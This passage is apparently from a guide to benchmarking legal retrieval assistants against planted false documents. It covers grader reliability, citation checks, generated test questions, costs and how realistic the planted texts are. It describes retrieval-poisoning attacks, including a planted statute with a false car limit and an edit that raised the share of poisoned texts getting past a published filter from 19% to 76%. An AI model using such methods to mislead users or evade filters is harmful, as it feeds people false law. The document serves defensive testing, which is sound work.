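
Testing three retrievers with each of two models on 200 questions, under seven attacks and one clean run, would produce 9,600 answers. Lawyers can't read them all, so language models will have to do most of the grading. But a grading model can agree with lawyers on most answers and still misgrade the important ones.

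In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models grade the same 900 answers from jailbreak tests as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. On one set, the reference grader marked 128 answers as compliant, while Llama 3.1 8B marked none. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. On another set, the share of answers marked compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% depending on the grader.

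The small graders mostly marked compliant answers as evasive, often because the harmful content appeared in a story or a historical account. A weak grader could make a similar mistake with legal advice. If an assistant states the false three-year limit and then recommends seeing a solicitor, the grader might mark the answer as cautious instead of as a successful attack.

In the worked example, suppose a grader recognises only half of the 74 successful attacks but grades the other answers correctly. The measured success rate would be 18.5%, half the true rate of 37%, even though the grader would agree with the lawyers on 163 of the 200 answers (81.5%).

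Counting how often each grader uses each label can expose this without any human labels. Bin Safi's rule flags a grader that uses a label at most a third as often as the competent grader that uses it second most. The rule applies only if the label is reasonably common, so it could miss the problem when attacks rarely succeed. Using a larger grader doesn't always help either, since a model with 21 billion parameters found slightly more compliance than a 117-billion-parameter model from the same release.

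Checking citations has its own difficulties. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of a decision and asked whether it supported, contradicted or did not address a claim. They measured how often a model accepted a false or unsupported claim:

$$\mathrm{FER}=P(\hat y=1\mid y\in\{-1,0\})$$

FER is the false entailment rate, ŷ is the model's label and y is the correct label. The labels are 1 for supported, −1 for contradicted and 0 for not addressed. Across all seven models, the rate was 4.3% for contradicted claims and 15.4% for claims the decision did not address.

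The models did worst on invented precedents, which they classified correctly 72% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B classified only 24% correctly. Software should therefore look up each cited case in an official list to confirm that it exists. This leaves the model the narrower task of checking whether a real case supports what the assistant wrote about it.

Graders may also rely on what they already know. One claim in PARCEL said an appeal was about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gave only the number of the statute, which does cover that offence, so several models wrongly marked the claim as supported. A grader for this benchmark needs to distinguish whether a claim is true in law from whether the document supports it, because a planted document can support a false claim.

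Automated graders can also be too strict. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 claims from a full retrieval system's answers that their grader had marked as unsupported. About 60% were fair summaries that the grader rejected because their wording differed too much from the source, and the rest were hallucinations.

PARCEL's labels deserve some caution because a language model wrote the claims and the paper reports no review of the finished labels by lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash, which helped build the dataset, also scored highest on it, at 97%. In Legal RAG Bench, GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own. Butler and Butler report 99% accuracy from an internal review, but using a judge from a different company would remove the doubt about self-grading.

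Disagreement between graders can help lawyers decide which answers to review. Of PARCEL's 3,396 claims, 158 fooled at least four of the seven models but only 8 fooled all seven, so a majority vote would miss many errors that a single dissenting grader would reveal. Lawyers could review every disagreement and a random sample of the answers all graders agreed on. Two lawyers should grade some of the same answers independently, and the tester should publish how often they differed. Bin Safi's human annotators agreed on only 79% to 85% of the answers that two of them rated.

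### Step 8: Create fresh questions and decide what to publish

Once a test is public, later models may learn its answers in training. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a program that generates new questions and works out the answers. The questions concern American bankruptcy law, which lets people keep some property from their creditors, such as up to $4,450 of a car's value. Legal experts encoded the federal rules and those of five states for the program to apply, and labelled more than 500 possessions with the rules that protect them.

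To make a question, the program picks a person's possessions and past addresses and uses templates checked by a legal professional to turn them into a story. It then searches the legally valid ways of applying the exemptions to find the one that protects the most property. The public benchmark has 9,765 of these tasks, and anyone can generate more.

This method could also help detect a false rule that the answer never mentions. Suppose the attacker plants a version of the statute with a limit of $2,000 for a car. For someone whose only possession is a car worth $4,000, the real rule leaves nothing for the creditors and the false one leaves $2,000. The tester can run the program with each rule and compare the assistant's answer with both results. If the assistant says the creditors can claim $2,000, it has probably applied the planted rule.

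OpenExempt supplies the statutes in the prompt, so a tester would need to move them into a searchable corpus first. It also leaves out vague standards, such as whether someone "reasonably" needs an item, because a program can't calculate a single right answer for them. Lawyers would still have to write questions about contested law.

Some of the benchmark's questions should require several steps. Servantez and colleagues added irrelevant facts and mistaken opinions to their stories. These additions had little effect on GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in simpler tasks, but the models did substantially worse when they had to produce a complete plan for protecting a person's property. The distracting statements were the same in both cases, so a benchmark with only simple questions could make a model look more robust than it is.

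New facts do not prevent every leak, since a model could still learn the templates or the rules. The tester should keep some templates private and replace them from time to time.

Publishing the planted texts is also risky because a false version of a real statute could end up in someone's corpus. The tester could instead publish the clean documents, grading instructions, scoring code and label counts, along with sample attacks set in an invented country like Norland. Bin Safi takes a similar approach, releasing the labels and code but restricting access to the models' answers. Outside researchers would still need a way to check the private material, such as applying for access or submitting a system for testing.

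### What it would cost

Zhao and colleagues spent about 6,000 Canadian dollars to collect and check their data. Law students took two to three hours to answer eight questions and earned $20 an hour. At that rate, answering 500 questions would take 125 to 188 hours and cost $2,500 to $3,750.

Checking the systems' results would probably cost more. Experts took over an hour per question to verify retrieved documents, which Zhao and colleagues had expected to be faster than doing the original research. If checking an answer also took an hour, reviewing 300 of the 9,600 answers would cost $6,000 at the students' rate, or $60,000 with qualified lawyers at an assumed $200 an hour. Students could check whether a statute was in force, leaving disputes about a judgment's meaning to the lawyers.

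A firm with less money could begin with repealed law and changed holdings, using its own retriever and model. It would do better to cut attacks than questions, because with very few questions it can't tell a good defence from a lucky one. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) offers public data in two languages, with questions for both lawyers and the general public. Using these questions could save some of the cost of writing new ones.

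### Is planted text too artificial?

Texts written for a benchmark may look nothing like the work of a real attacker. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published tests of defences against poisoning and found that at least 8 used planted texts containing the exact question. In another 5, a defence could identify the planted texts by their unusual length or repetition. A defence can score well on such tests by detecting these features, without recognising that a text is false.

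They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's original texts and changed nothing else, an edit an attacker could make in seconds. The retriever still found 93% of the texts, and the share that got past RAGuard, a published filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt, rose from 19% to 76%.

They suggest that testers check two things before trying any defence: the share of planted texts that contain the question word for word, and the share whose length falls within the range of the clean documents, leaving out the shortest and longest 5%. A benchmark that passes both checks may still contain other clues, and the checks did not reliably predict how well a particular defence would work against a particular attack.

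The tester can also include real documents that could mislead an assistant, such as the Georgia court orders with fictional cases, a law firm's outdated note or a superseded copy of a statute. If a defence catches the planted texts but misses these, it has probably learned to recognise the benchmark's style.

For the remaining texts, the tester could mix planted and genuine documents and ask lawyers to pick out the planted ones without looking anything up. If they can tell from the writing alone, the texts need rewriting before the test begins.
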